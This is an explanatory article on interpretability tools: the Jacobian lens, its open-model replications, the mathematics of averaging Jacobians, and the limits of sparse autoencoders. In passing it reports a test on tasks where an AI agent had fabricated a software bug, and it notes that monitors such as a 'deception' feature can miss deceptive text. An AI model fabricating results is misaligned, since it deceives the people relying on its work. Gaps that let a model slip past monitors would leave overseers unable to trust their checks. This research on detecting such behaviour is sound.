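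A model can also use information that never appears in the lens's readout. When Sonnet 4.5 continued text with a fixed line width, it broke lines in roughly the right places, although no numbers appeared in the readout. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed one answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement had no effect on where the model broke lines.

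To test J-space more broadly, the researchers removed the 10 most active J-lens vectors at every position, across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for any word that was among the 10 most likely next tokens in a normal run, so that the test wouldn't just stop the model from writing its answer. With the widest band, accuracy on two-hop questions fell from near-perfect to near zero.

Across 14 tasks, performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, grammar judgements and extracting answers from a passage. It fell below that of an intact Haiku 4.5 on translation, summarisation, analogies, sonnets and trivia questions. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, probably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

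Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between automatic processing and flexible reasoning. The trivia result doesn't fit neatly, since Anthropic lists recalling a single fact among the abilities that don't involve J-space. The form of the answer could also explain the results. Most of the tasks the model could still do required it to choose or copy an answer, while most of those it did worse on required it to produce new text. J-lens vectors represent effects on later words as well as the next one, so removing them could disrupt writing even when it requires little reasoning.

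Another experiment used training to test the link between J-space and behaviour. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write an ethical reflection when someone interrupted a task and asked for one, then tested it without asking. On tasks where an agent had already fabricated a software bug, training lowered the model's average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-lens vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but left the original model's score at 0.25. The removal therefore undid most of the improvement on this test, though a smaller share on a second one. Nanda thinks the experiment adds little support for the paper's main claims, because several other theories of language models could have led researchers to try it.

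### Comparing the three lenses

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, covering two-hop facts, word associations, translation, arithmetic, poetry and typing errors. For each prompt, they knew in advance which unstated concept the model should compute. A lens succeeded if the word for that concept appeared near the top of its list at any layer.

| | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens |
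|---|---|---|---|
| Map before the unembedding matrix | None | Trained affine map | Averaged Jacobian |
| Finding unstated concepts | Second | Last | First on all six sets |
| Effect of removing the concept's direction on two-hop questions | About half that of the J-lens | About half that of the J-lens | Largest |
| Predicting the next token | Second through most layers | First | Last through most layers |

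The J-lens was only slightly better than the logit lens on two-hop facts and associations, but clearly better on the other four sets. The logit lens often showed the same concepts in later layers, and Gurnee and colleagues still consider it very useful.

The tuned lens tends to give the final answer early. On a prompt where the J-lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red", the tuned lens gives "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the network. Because it is trained to match the final prediction, it learns to use whatever usually accompanies an answer, and so can output conclusions that the model has not yet computed. In the early layers, its matrix was effectively the identity, and its better predictions came from the constant vector, which is the same for every input.

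Gurnee and colleagues accept the J-lens's poor next-token predictions because its purpose is to show what the model is computing, not to guess its output early. Their other tests support this, since the directions that best predicted the next token were not those whose removal had the largest effect. However, the comparison counts whether the expected word appears and doesn't penalise irrelevant words beside it, so it gives no false-positive rate for someone reading a list without knowing the answer.

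### Replications on open models

Anthropic released code for the method, and researchers have tried it on models with public weights. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia applied it to Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 sequences of 128 tokens. Nanda concludes that the core claims hold, although individual results vary.

The translation and typing-error tests replicated. Swapping words before the model named an item had a weak but positive effect. The middle layers formed a distinct group, but its boundaries were less clear than in Claude. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed. Nanda thinks this could be due to mistakes in the replication or to a less capable model.

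The two-hop result is harder to interpret. Swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and involved pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. If so, the test can't distinguish two-step reasoning from the simpler explanation he describes. The strongest evidence against that explanation still comes from Anthropic's own models.

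The three researchers also found that on ambiguous text, such as a line that might be prose or verse, the readout often contained Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean". Subtracting these tokens' vectors made the model worse at recognising puns, rhymes and requests for wordplay. However, removing the vectors had little effect, and the test used only two prompts per category, chosen because the tokens were prominent in them. Nanda thinks the J-lens may be revealing an algorithm here as well as variables, since the tokens may mark a procedure for resolving ambiguity.

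*JLence*, a code repository that has not been peer reviewed, reimplements the method from a third party's description on four Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. When Gemma 2 9B was asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" reached the top of the J-lens list at layer 25 and the top of the logit lens list at layer 31. The swap from France to China also changed several answers at once, but in Gemma 2 9B it changed the answer for Germany's capital to Beijing too. The vector for France may therefore contain much that European countries share.

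The J-lens sometimes predicted the next token better than the logit lens. At layer 19 of Qwen 2.5 7B, its top word matched the model's own next-token prediction 10.7 per cent of the time, compared with 2.7 per cent for the logit lens. Which lens does better on this measure may depend on the model.

*JLence* did not reproduce the division between flexible and automatic tasks. Swapping Spanish for French changed both the language of the continuation and the answer to a question about it. Removing the most active J-lens vectors didn't make reasoning collapse, and removing random directions was at least as harmful.

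A further test removed 40 fixed directions from Gemma 2 9B. Multi-step reasoning fell by 35.6 per cent, compared with 31.8 per cent when random directions were removed, which the repository lists as a failure. But automatic abilities fell by only 17.4 per cent, compared with 42.9 per cent for random directions. Relative to random removal, the damage was concentrated in reasoning, which partly fits Gurnee and colleagues' account. *JLence* attributes the differences to the size of the models and the way Anthropic decomposes activations. Testing larger open models with the original ablation procedure would help separate these explanations.

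Replicating the lens doesn't require much compute. In *JLence*, computing the matrices for the 9-billion-parameter model took about 20 minutes on a laptop. Nanda's group built a lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model from four sequences in about an hour on eight GPUs, and the lens seemed to work reasonably well.

### What a list of words leaves out

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can't directly name a concept that takes several tokens. "Blackmail" appears only as "black", and "prompt injection" as two separate words. Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a template lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they averaged activations at the end of passages where that word would naturally come next, subtracted the average for all the other words, and corrected for how activations usually vary. These vectors found long words about as reliably as short ones. They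 also allowed swaps that the J-lens could not make, such as Tchaikovsky for Beethoven. However, the template lens sometimes shows the answer too early, as the tuned lens does, and someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance.

A list of words also doesn't record how the concepts fit together. The words "red", "blue", "cube" and "ball" could describe a red cube and a blue ball, or a blue cube and a red ball. Gurnee and colleagues think models may organise concepts into roles and relations that the lens cannot detect.

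In roughly the first third of the network, the lists are mostly noise. Either these layers contain little that the model could put into words, or the average Jacobian is a poor approximation so far from the output. To test this without the lens, the researchers mixed the embeddings of two countries in different proportions. In the early layers, the activation changed gradually with the mixture. From about 38 per cent of the way through the network, where the lens becomes readable, the activation switched sharply from one country to the other. The model does change at that depth, but the earlier layers may still hold content in a form that the lens can't read.

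Even in the middle layers, the researchers can't make sense of some lists, and they haven't measured how often this happens. The cause could be noise in the average, concepts without a single-token name, or something meaningful that they don't recognise. Auditors can therefore use the lens to find things to investigate, but a list without worrying words doesn't show that a model is safe.

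## What does averaging Jacobians over inputs discard?

Averaging can erase an effect that is strong on every input. In the two-input network that computes |x₁ − x₂|, the Jacobian is (1, −1) when x₁ is larger and (−1, 1) when x₂ is larger. If both cases are equally common, the average is (0, 0), the same as for a network that ignores its inputs.

Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians in the Jacobian lens to isolate a model's general disposition to put a concept into words. The small network has no such disposition, because its responses to x₁ in the two cases have nothing in common. What averaging loses in a language model depends on how much of the model's computation changes with context in this way.

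### What the average gets right

Adding the same small vector to an activation in every context changes the final residual stream, on average, by approximately the average Jacobian times that vector. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that a J-lens vector is therefore the direction that raises its token's score most steeply, to first order, on average across contexts. In the small network, raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the output on half of the inputs and lowers it on the other half, so the average change is zero even though x₁ affects the output on every input.

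The average Jacobian also depends on which inputs are used. If x₁ were larger on three-quarters of them, the average would be (0.5, −0.5). In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence in language models. They fitted Jacobian lenses on 100 English texts and on 100 Chinese texts, then applied both to the same activations from 80 prompts. On Ministral-3-8B, the English and Chinese lenses ranked different tokens first on 64 to 100 per cent of the prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on separate texts in the same language differed in their top token on only 1 to 10 per cent.

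Adding more texts of the same kind doesn't remove the J-lens's dependence on the kind of text used. *U-Space* (2026) reports that on Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed about as often with 300 texts each as with 100, which is roughly the number of prompts suggested in the J-lens reference code.

Some of the disagreement between the English and Chinese lenses is only about wording. For a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave the Chinese word for London. He et al. split each top token's score into contributions from features that many vocabulary tokens share. When the two lenses disagreed, the same feature made the largest contribution in 44 per cent of cases on Qwen and about 60 per cent on Ministral. The language of a readout is therefore weak evidence about the language in which a model works internally.

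### Shared and context-specific effects

Ostrow and colleagues developed a theory of which effects survive averaging. Let K(c, τ) be the Jacobian from an activation to the final residual stream τ tokens later, where the context c is a text and a position in it. They start with a simplified model in which every such Jacobian is a sum of channels, some shared by all contexts and some specific to one:

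K(c, τ) = Σᵢ e^(Tχᵢ + τγᵢ) uᵢvᵢ* + (channels specific to c)

Each shared channel, or mode, has an input direction vᵢ and an output direction uᵢ. T is the number of layers left before the output, and χᵢ is the rate at which the effect grows or shrinks per layer. The complex number γᵢ describes how the effect changes from one token to the next. Its real part gives growth or decay, and its imaginary part gives rotation, including changes of sign. The growth rates are finite-time Lyapunov exponents, which researchers use to measure how disturbances spread in physical systems such as fluids.

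Averaging over the next H tokens multiplies each shared channel by

f = (1/H) Σ e^(τγᵢ), with τ running from 1 to H

When averaged over later tokens, an effect that stays the same at every token keeps its full strength. One that halves at each token keeps about 1 per cent of its strength in an average over 100 tokens, and one that changes sign at each token cancels completely over any even number of tokens. The average therefore works like a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through and removes fast ones. A document's topic changes slowly, for example, while the type of word changes almost every token.

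Context-specific channels shrink for a different reason. If the same input direction produces unrelated responses in different contexts, averaging largely cancels them. If the expected overlap between the responses in two contexts is at most 1 per cent of the mean squared gain of the context-specific part, the gain of that part after averaging is at most 10 per cent of the leading shared gain. This bound assumes that the context-specific responses are typically no stronger than the shared ones. The small network violates that assumption because it has no shared part.

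### Three factors

Real Jacobians need not divide so neatly, so Ostrow and colleagues also derive a result that requires no shared channels. Let G_c be the average of K(c, τ) over all the lags τ in one context, and let v be an input direction of length 1. They define three quantities, where E denotes an average over its subscripts and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector:

magnitude: a(v) = E_(c,τ) ‖K(c, τ)v‖

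lag coherence: ρ_τ(v) = E_c ‖G_c v‖ / E_(c,τ) ‖K(c, τ)v‖

context coherence: ρ_c(v) = ‖E_c G_c v‖ / E_c ‖G_c v‖

Magnitude is the average size of the response, regardless of its direction. Lag coherence is the fraction of the magnitude that remains after averaging the response over later tokens within a context. Context coherence is the fraction of this remainder that is left after also averaging over contexts. Both coherences lie between 0 and 1, and are set to 0 if their denominator is 0.

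Multiplying the three together cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the length of the average Jacobian's response to v. The leading gain is therefore

σ₁ = max over v of a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The second gain is the maximum of the same product over directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. The table below gives the factors for one output, measured at the next two tokens in two equally common contexts.

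| Effect of a small change | Context A | Context B | Magnitude | Lag coherence | Context coherence | Size of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Short-lived | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Alternating | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed by context | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Ostrow and colleagues give the instruction "today is opposite day" as an example of context that changes how a model has to process everything else. Effects that depend on such an instruction would resemble those in the last row.

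The small network has no later tokens, so its lag coherence is 1. Along the direction (1, −1)/√2, its output changes at a rate of 1.41 at (3, 1) and −1.41 at (1, 3). The two rates have the same magnitude but average to zero, so the context coherence is 0. If x₁ were larger than x₂ on three-quarters of the inputs, the context coherence would be 0.5 and the leading gain would be 0.71.

Starting one layer later avoids the loss. The Jacobian from the hidden layer to the output is (1, 1) at both inputs, so its context coherence is 1. The step that depends on context, choosing which number to subtract, happens before the hidden layer. Context-dependent steps could also come early in language models, which would help explain why J-lens readouts are mostly noise in early layers and clearer in later ones.

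The formula for the leading gain holds for any collection of matrices, so it can't be evidence about how language models work. It shows how averaging can remove an effect, but experiments are needed to find out which effects are lost. The split between the two coherences depends on the order of averaging, and Ostrow and colleagues average over lags before contexts.

### Strong channels and common activations

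None of the three factors measures how much activations vary along a direction. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction selected by averaging can account for almost none of the variance in activations or almost all of it. In their example, two directions have equal gains. The first has the same effect everywhere, but the second's effect changes sign between contexts and between tokens, so averaging keeps only the first. If activations have a variance of 0.01 along the first direction and 1 along the second, the first accounts for about 1 per cent of the total variance. Swapping the two variances raises its share to 99 per cent without changing any Jacobian.

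The J-lens's word vectors also have this property. A token's vector is a weighted sum of the average Jacobian's input directions, where each weight is the direction's gain times the inner product of the corresponding output direction with the token's unembedding vector. An input direction with zero gain therefore contributes nothing to any token's vector, however much activations vary along it.

Ostrow and colleagues note that this agrees with the finding that J-space explains at most about 10 per cent of activation variance. The theory doesn't predict that figure, since 90 per cent would also have been compatible with it. Their explanation of another result is more specific. When researchers asked Claude to concentrate on one subject while working on another, the first subject appeared in the readout. A subject that a model represents across many tokens should have high lag coherence, so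 the theory implies that the lens would favour it.

### Single and averaged Jacobians in open models

An average Jacobian can have gains unlike those of any matrix that went into it. Suppose one Jacobian multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 1, and another does the reverse. Their average multiplies both inputs by 5.5, which hides the fact that each original Jacobian amplifies one input ten times as much as the other.

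To see whether this happens in practice, Ostrow and colleagues computed exact Jacobians for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3 14B. They used 96 prompts from 16 datasets, including Wikipedia in six languages, code, poems, contracts and recipes. They computed eight Jacobians per prompt, or 768 per model. Each Jacobian maps small changes at the middle block to changes at the last block, one token ahead.

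They then made two-dimensional plots of each matrix's 100 largest gains and of its leading singular vectors. In all four models, the average differed visibly from the individual Jacobians, so an average Jacobian may not resemble a typical one. Every Jacobian had the same lag, so the test covered only averaging over contexts. A two-dimensional plot also cannot show how much useful information the average has lost.

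### Testing the theory on a task with known features

Ostrow and colleagues tested the three factors on a hidden Markov model, a process that produces tokens from states an observer cannot see directly. The model has three hidden states, each moving around its own ring of positions. At each step, a state either moves a fixed number of positions, sometimes with a small random shift, or jumps to a random position. Only about one token in five reveals the states, so predicting well requires retaining information about the last states revealed.

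The researchers compared the Bayes filter, which calculates the best possible predictions, with a two-layer transformer trained on 500,000 sequences of 192 tokens. They could derive the filter's average Jacobian exactly. They trained eight transformers for each version of the task.

| Factor varied | Change to the three states | Values predicted for the Bayes filter | Order of the states in the transformers' lenses |
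|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Probability of not jumping: 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95 | 0.82, 1.23, 1.50 | As predicted in every run |
| Lag coherence | Places moved per step on a ring of eight: 0, 2 or 4 | 1, 0.35, 0.24 | As predicted in every run at the first layer, and in all but one at the second |
| Context coherence | Probability that the token shows the opposite state: 50, 12.5 or 0 per cent | 0, 0.75, 1 | As predicted, but with noisier results |

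In the last version, each state has only two positions, and a key in the previous token determines whether to reverse what the current token shows. One state is reversed half the time, so its two opposite effects should cancel, as in the small network. They cancelled in the Bayes filter, but in the transformers that state's context coherence was much higher than predicted, while the coherence of the other two states was lower than predicted.

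Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may tend to represent information in a way that doesn't depend on context. For example, a transformer could use the key to work out the true state, then process that state the same way every time. This could explain the result at the second layer but not at the first, because the first-layer lens starts from token embeddings, which carry no information about the previous token. Several of the lens's directions also matched other patterns, such as the key itself and whether the token revealed the states.

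The theory also predicts how a state's speed trades off against its probability of not jumping. A state that moves a quarter of the way round the ring at each step, with a 0.95 probability of not jumping, should have the same gain as a stationary state with a probability of about 0.65. The stationary state should therefore come first in the lens only if its probability is above that value. To find such crossing points at four speeds, the researchers trained 220 transformers. The measured points differed from the predictions by up to about 0.07, in opposite directions at the two layers.

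These results are good evidence that coherence affects what a lens finds in a small network trained on a simple task. Ostrow and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only toy models. A test on a large model would be harder because nobody knows its features in advance.

### Lenses for other time scales

An alternating effect disappears because the ordinary lens gives every lag the same weight. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of ω-J-lenses that weight the lags differently:

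J^ω = E_c (1/H) Σ e^(−iωτ) K(c, τ)

Setting ω to 0 gives the ordinary average. Setting it to π multiplies successive lags alternately by −1 and 1, so effects that change sign at every token add up and steady effects cancel. Intermediate values pick out effects that take longer to repeat. In the hidden Markov task, each lens gave the most weight to the state whose speed matched ω, but the published plot comes from a single training run.

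The researchers suggest using these lenses to study syntax and other information that changes from word to word, but they haven't tried this on a language model. The lenses still average over contexts, so they can't recover an effect that one context reverses. To find those effects, the researchers suggest looking for directions with low context coherence.

Another option is to average JᵀJ, a squared version of the Jacobian in which opposite signs don't cancel. In the small network, this matrix has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) at both inputs, so the average is the same matrix. Its strongest direction is (1, −1)/√2, with a typical gain of 1.41. The average shows that the difference between the two input coordinates matters, but not whether increasing it raises or lowers the output. It also discards the output directions, so it can't be converted directly into a list of words.

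*JLD* (Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik, 2026) uses this average to measure how different two images look to people. Saini and colleagues fitted it to an image model, DINOv2-S, using 100 unlabelled images. The 64 strongest of the 384 directions accounted for 76.5 per cent of the total squared sensitivity. Comparing images along only those directions raised the correlation with human ratings on one dataset from 0.784 to 0.850. Directions fitted to a single image had a median overlap of 0.72 with the set fitted to the 100 images, about the same as the overlap between two ways of fitting one image. The model therefore seems sensitive to similar directions across images, though the squared average cannot show whether its responses have the same sign.

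### The average as a line of best fit

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, interpret the average Jacobian as an approximate least-squares fit. Let f(h) be the average of the final residual-stream vectors at the current and later positions, as a function of the activation h. Among all linear maps with a constant term, the one that predicts f(h) with the smallest mean squared error has the slope matrix

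W* = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

Here Cov is the covariance, which measures how quantities vary together. By Stein's lemma, if h is Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions), the average Jacobian of f equals W* exactly. The proof uses integration by parts to turn the average slope of f into an average of f times the slope of the log probability density. For a Gaussian, the slope of the log density is linear in h, so the result is a covariance.

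Even when the lemma applies, the best linear fit can miss all of a function's dependence on its inputs. If x₁ and x₂ are independent standard Gaussian variables, the average Jacobian and the least-squares slope of |x₁ − x₂| are both (0, 0), so the best linear prediction is a constant, about 1.13.

Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, since a few values are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Such outliers can make a function's least-squares slope very different from its average slope. For example, a function might leave numbers between −1 and 1 unchanged and be flat outside that range. If 99 per cent of the inputs are 0.5 or −0.5 and 1 per cent are 100 or −100, with both signs equally common, the average slope is 0.99, but the least-squares slope is about 0.012 because the squared error depends mostly on the outliers.

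Yan and colleagues had already derived a formula for this discrepancy:

W* − E[J] = E[(f(h) − E[f(h)]) r(h)ᵀ]

The vector r(h) is the difference between the actual slope of the log density and the slope for a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, so the disagreement is about the size of r(h). On Qwen3-8B, they report that r(h) shrinks towards the output, as does the error that remains even with the best linear map. They use this to explain the lens's failure in early layers. However, their formula for the total error adds a squared prediction error to the size of a difference between two matrices, which have different units. The effect of a wrong slope on the predictions also depends on how much activations vary along each direction, and outliers make that variation very uneven.

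Another difficulty would remain even if the activations were Gaussian. The output depends on both h and the rest of the text, which are usually related. In a text about France, for instance, an activation that represents France tends to occur alongside other mentions of the country. A regression attributes the influence of those mentions to the activation, while a Jacobian measures the effect of changing the activation alone.

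He and colleagues used the same English texts to fit a Jacobian lens and a lens based on ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients. On Qwen3.5-9B, the two lenses ranked different tokens first on 49 to 92 per cent of prompts, depending on the layer. The penalty and differences in what each lens predicts may explain part of the disagreement, but the result still suggests that the average Jacobian is not interchangeable with a fitted linear map in practice.

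### A few pairs of positions

Yan and colleagues also examined how much each pair of positions contributes to the average by measuring the squared size of the Jacobian for every pair. This work doesn't rely on Stein's lemma. A small fraction of pairs accounted for most of the total, especially in later layers. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or to a nearby one. Others involved positions that affected many later tokens or responded to many earlier ones.

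They then rebuilt the lens for Qwen3-8B from only the strongest pairs, and counted how many combinations of layer and position had an expected but unstated concept among the top 10 tokens. Across six sets of prompts, the average count was 18.7 with the original lens, 22.1 with the strongest 20 per cent of pairs, and 16.5 with the strongest 1 per cent. Weak pairs can therefore add noise, but discarding too many removes useful information. On multi-hop questions, filtering slightly lowered the count. The measure also doesn't penalise irrelevant words among the top tokens.

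Removing the pairs that linked a position to itself lowered the average count to 15.0 and made the lens worse at predicting the next token. Ostrow and colleagues leave these pairs out of their theory because the theory's lags start at the next token. If the current position were included, their three factors would still multiply to give the gain. But an effect confined to that position would count as short-lived, and averaging over many later tokens would almost remove it.

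## What do sparse autoencoder features keep of an activation, and what do they lose?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions from activations, without using the model's derivatives. Unlike the Jacobian lens, which is limited to one direction per vocabulary token, an SAE can have features for things that have no single-word name. However, these features may not match the ones the model uses.

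### From activation to features and back

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of coefficients z, most of which are zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its coefficient and adds up the results to give a reconstruction x̂:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The vectors b_enc and b_dec are learned constants, and f is a function such as ReLU that sets many coefficients to zero. To train an SAE, researchers run a model on a large body of text, collect the activations at one layer, and adjust the SAE's weights to minimise the average of

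‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the sum of the coefficients, and λ sets its weight.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the middle of Gemma 2 2B, where each activation has 2,304 numbers. Each SAE had 73,728 features, with 80 to 320 active at a time. The encoder and decoder together had about 340 million weights, and training took about 12 hours on one GPU.

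The L1 penalty shrinks the coefficients, which makes the reconstruction too small. If an activation consists of one unit of a single feature, the SAE minimises (1 − z)² + λz, which gives z = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the coefficient is 0.9 instead of 1. A top-k SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest coefficients. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) uses this version on a transformer trained on neural data, with squared error as the only loss. Two other variants are BatchTopK, which applies the limit to a batch of activations so that some can use more features than others, and JumpReLU, which learns the threshold a coefficient has to pass.

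### Projections and coefficients

Projections and coefficients both measure how much of a feature an activation contains, but they can disagree. A projection is the inner product of the activation with the feature's direction. A coefficient is the amount of the feature in a sum that rebuilds the activation. For example, in a dictionary with three features, the activation (1.6, 0.8) could be the sum of one unit of each of the first two.

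| Feature | Projection | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.6 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0 |

Both active features have projections of 1.6 because their directions overlap, so each projection includes part of the other feature. The inactive feature still has a projection of 0.8, so someone ranking features by projection would conclude that all three were present.

Solving for coefficients removes the overlap, but the answer isn't always unique. The same activation is also exactly 1.6 units of (1, 0) plus 0.8 units of (0, 1), which uses only two features. The L1 penalty is lower for the original answer because its coefficients add up to 2 instead of 2.4. A rule that allows two active features permits either answer. The coefficients therefore depend on the dictionary and the sparsity rule as well as on the activation.

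An SAE's encoder also has to find the coefficients in a single step. If the dictionary contained only the first two features, encoder weights of (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) would give the right coefficients for any combination of them. The first set of weights differs from the first feature's direction, (1, 0), because it subtracts the overlap with the second feature. Once the dictionary also includes (0, 1), no weights and constant for the second feature give the right coefficient both when each feature is active alone and when the first two are active together, so the encoder can only approximate the solution. The search that finds J-space components avoids this limit by adjusting its coefficients repeatedly, which takes more computation.

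### Naming the features

Training produces unlabeled directions, so researchers usually ask a language model to describe them. Korznikov and colleagues chose 200 features at random from each SAE and collected up to 15 passages that most activated each one. They used GPT-4o-mini to write a short description of what the passages had in common, such as "math expressions". They then gave a second copy of the model the description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the feature, and had it predict which ones did. The feature's score is the share of correct predictions.

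*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) mainly used a test called fuzzing, in which a language model reads a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens activate the feature. In simulation, an older test that needs much more computing, a model predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the predictions are compared with the real values.

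These scores measure how well a description predicts when a feature is active, so a description could score perfectly even if the feature has no effect on the model's output.

### The part that the features don't rebuild

The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the activations. A JumpReLU SAE with 160 active features reached 0.85 in Korznikov and colleagues' tests, so its average squared error was 15 per cent of the variance.

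How much losing that part matters depends on which directions it contains. For example, swapping J-space components often changes a model's answers, although they explain at most about 10 per cent of the variance. An SAE that explains 85 per cent of the variance could in principle miss all of a component that size.

A more direct test replaces the activation with its reconstruction, runs the rest of the model, and measures how much worse the model predicts text. Heap and colleagues compare this increase in the loss with the increase from replacing the activation with zeros. This comparison can make a substantial increase look small. If zeros raised the loss, measured in natural logarithms, by 10 and the reconstruction raised it by 0.5, the ratio would be 0.05, but the reconstruction would still cut the typical probability of the correct next token by about 39 per cent.

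Researchers can avoid this damage by adding the error back to the reconstruction, as Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) did in *A is for Absorption*. The model's output then stays the same until they change a feature. However, the error may contribute to that output, and it has no label.

The reconstruction error contains more than noise. Chanin and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues, who found that part of the error doesn't break down into linear directions. If so, a larger dictionary of the same kind may not capture that part.

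Rare features probably account for another part of the error. Korznikov and colleagues studied this with artificial activations of 100 numbers each, made by adding up about 20 features at a time from a set of 3,200 random directions. They gave each SAE the right dictionary size and the right number of active features.

When some features were far more common than others, as in real text, all four kinds of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but the top-k SAE recovered 43 per cent of the true features and the other three 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, because learning a common feature reduces the average error more than learning a rare one. Even when every feature was equally common, a BatchTopK SAE found close matches for only 3 of the 3,200 features, while the top-k SAE recovered 99.9 per cent.

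This test may be harder for an SAE than a real network's activations, because it has one active feature for every five dimensions, compared with about one for every 14 in an SAE that uses 160 features on Gemma. Korznikov and colleagues argue that real activations would be harder because their features are correlated. Either way, the experiment shows that an SAE can rebuild activations fairly well from mostly wrong features.

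### Features that split and features with holes

A larger dictionary often divides one feature into several, which is called feature splitting. For example, a "math" feature may become "algebra" and "geometry" features. In an SAE for the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found separate features for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". Splitting does little harm if people can find all the resulting features, but it means they can't tell how many concepts the model has by counting features.

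Absorption is harder to notice. A feature that seems to represent a general concept does not activate on some examples of it, because a more specific feature represents that part of the activation instead.

The sparsity rule can stop a "starts with S" feature from activating on the word "short". Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that the activation at the word "short" is their sum. Two separate features reconstruct it with coefficients of 1 and 1, for a total of 2. One feature along the sum reconstructs it equally well with a coefficient of √2, or about 1.41. Both the L1 penalty and a limit on the number of active features favour the single merged feature. The "starts with S" feature then has a coefficient of zero on "short", even though the activation's projection onto its direction is still 1. In this case the projection is a better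 measure than the coefficient of whether the activation contains "starts with S".

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the explanation with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four entries recovered them perfectly. When the second feature occurred only alongside the first, the SAE merged the first feature's direction into the second entry and turned the first entry off whenever the second feature was active. The two unrelated features were unaffected.

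They found the same pattern in a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One feature at layer 3 appeared to detect words beginning with "S", with an F1 score of 0.81 (which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of "S" words detected). It did not activate on "short", but a feature specific to that word did. The second feature's direction overlapped only slightly with the "starts with S" direction, but the feature was about five times as active as the general one normally is, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

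To test whether the model used this contribution, the researchers asked it for the first letter of "short" and turned off features one at a time. Turning off the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that feature's direction, turning off the feature no longer had a significant effect.

Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active features. The true rate is probably higher than the measured one, because the test counts only cases in which a single feature takes over and the general feature is completely inactive. The test also stops working after layer 17, because attention has moved the letter information to another token by then. In safety monitoring, a feature labelled "deception" could look reliable on its strongest examples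 but fail to activate on some deceptive text.

To address this problem, Bussmann and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. The second SAE split an "Einstein" feature into parts including "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Chanin and colleagues consider this approach promising. Matryoshka SAEs, a later attempt, build a hierarchy into the dictionary. On Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, Matryoshka SAEs recovered slightly more of the moderately common features than other designs did, but missed some of the most common ones.

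### Different dictionaries for the same model

Two SAEs can also learn different features because they started from different random weights. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose on this, *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that SAEs can behave alike without having reproducible features.

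A possible reason is that training doesn't move the features very far. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that the loss levelled off early, while the feature directions were still close to their random starting points. They therefore trained SAEs with some of the learning restricted. One version kept its random feature directions fixed, and another kept its random encoder fixed except for the thresholds.

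| Measure | Fully trained | Fixed random directions | Fixed random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (JumpReLU, 160 active features) | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of the best single feature at detecting a concept (BatchTopK, 225 active) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Score for editing one fact without changing others (BatchTopK, 160 or more active) | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The second row is the most damaging for SAEs. The concepts included professions, sentiment, languages and news topics, and guessing would score 0.50. With tens of thousands of random directions, a few will match a given concept by chance, so finding a feature that detects a concept is weak evidence that the SAE has learned it. The last row tests edits such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. Learned features did this clearly better than fixed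 random ones.

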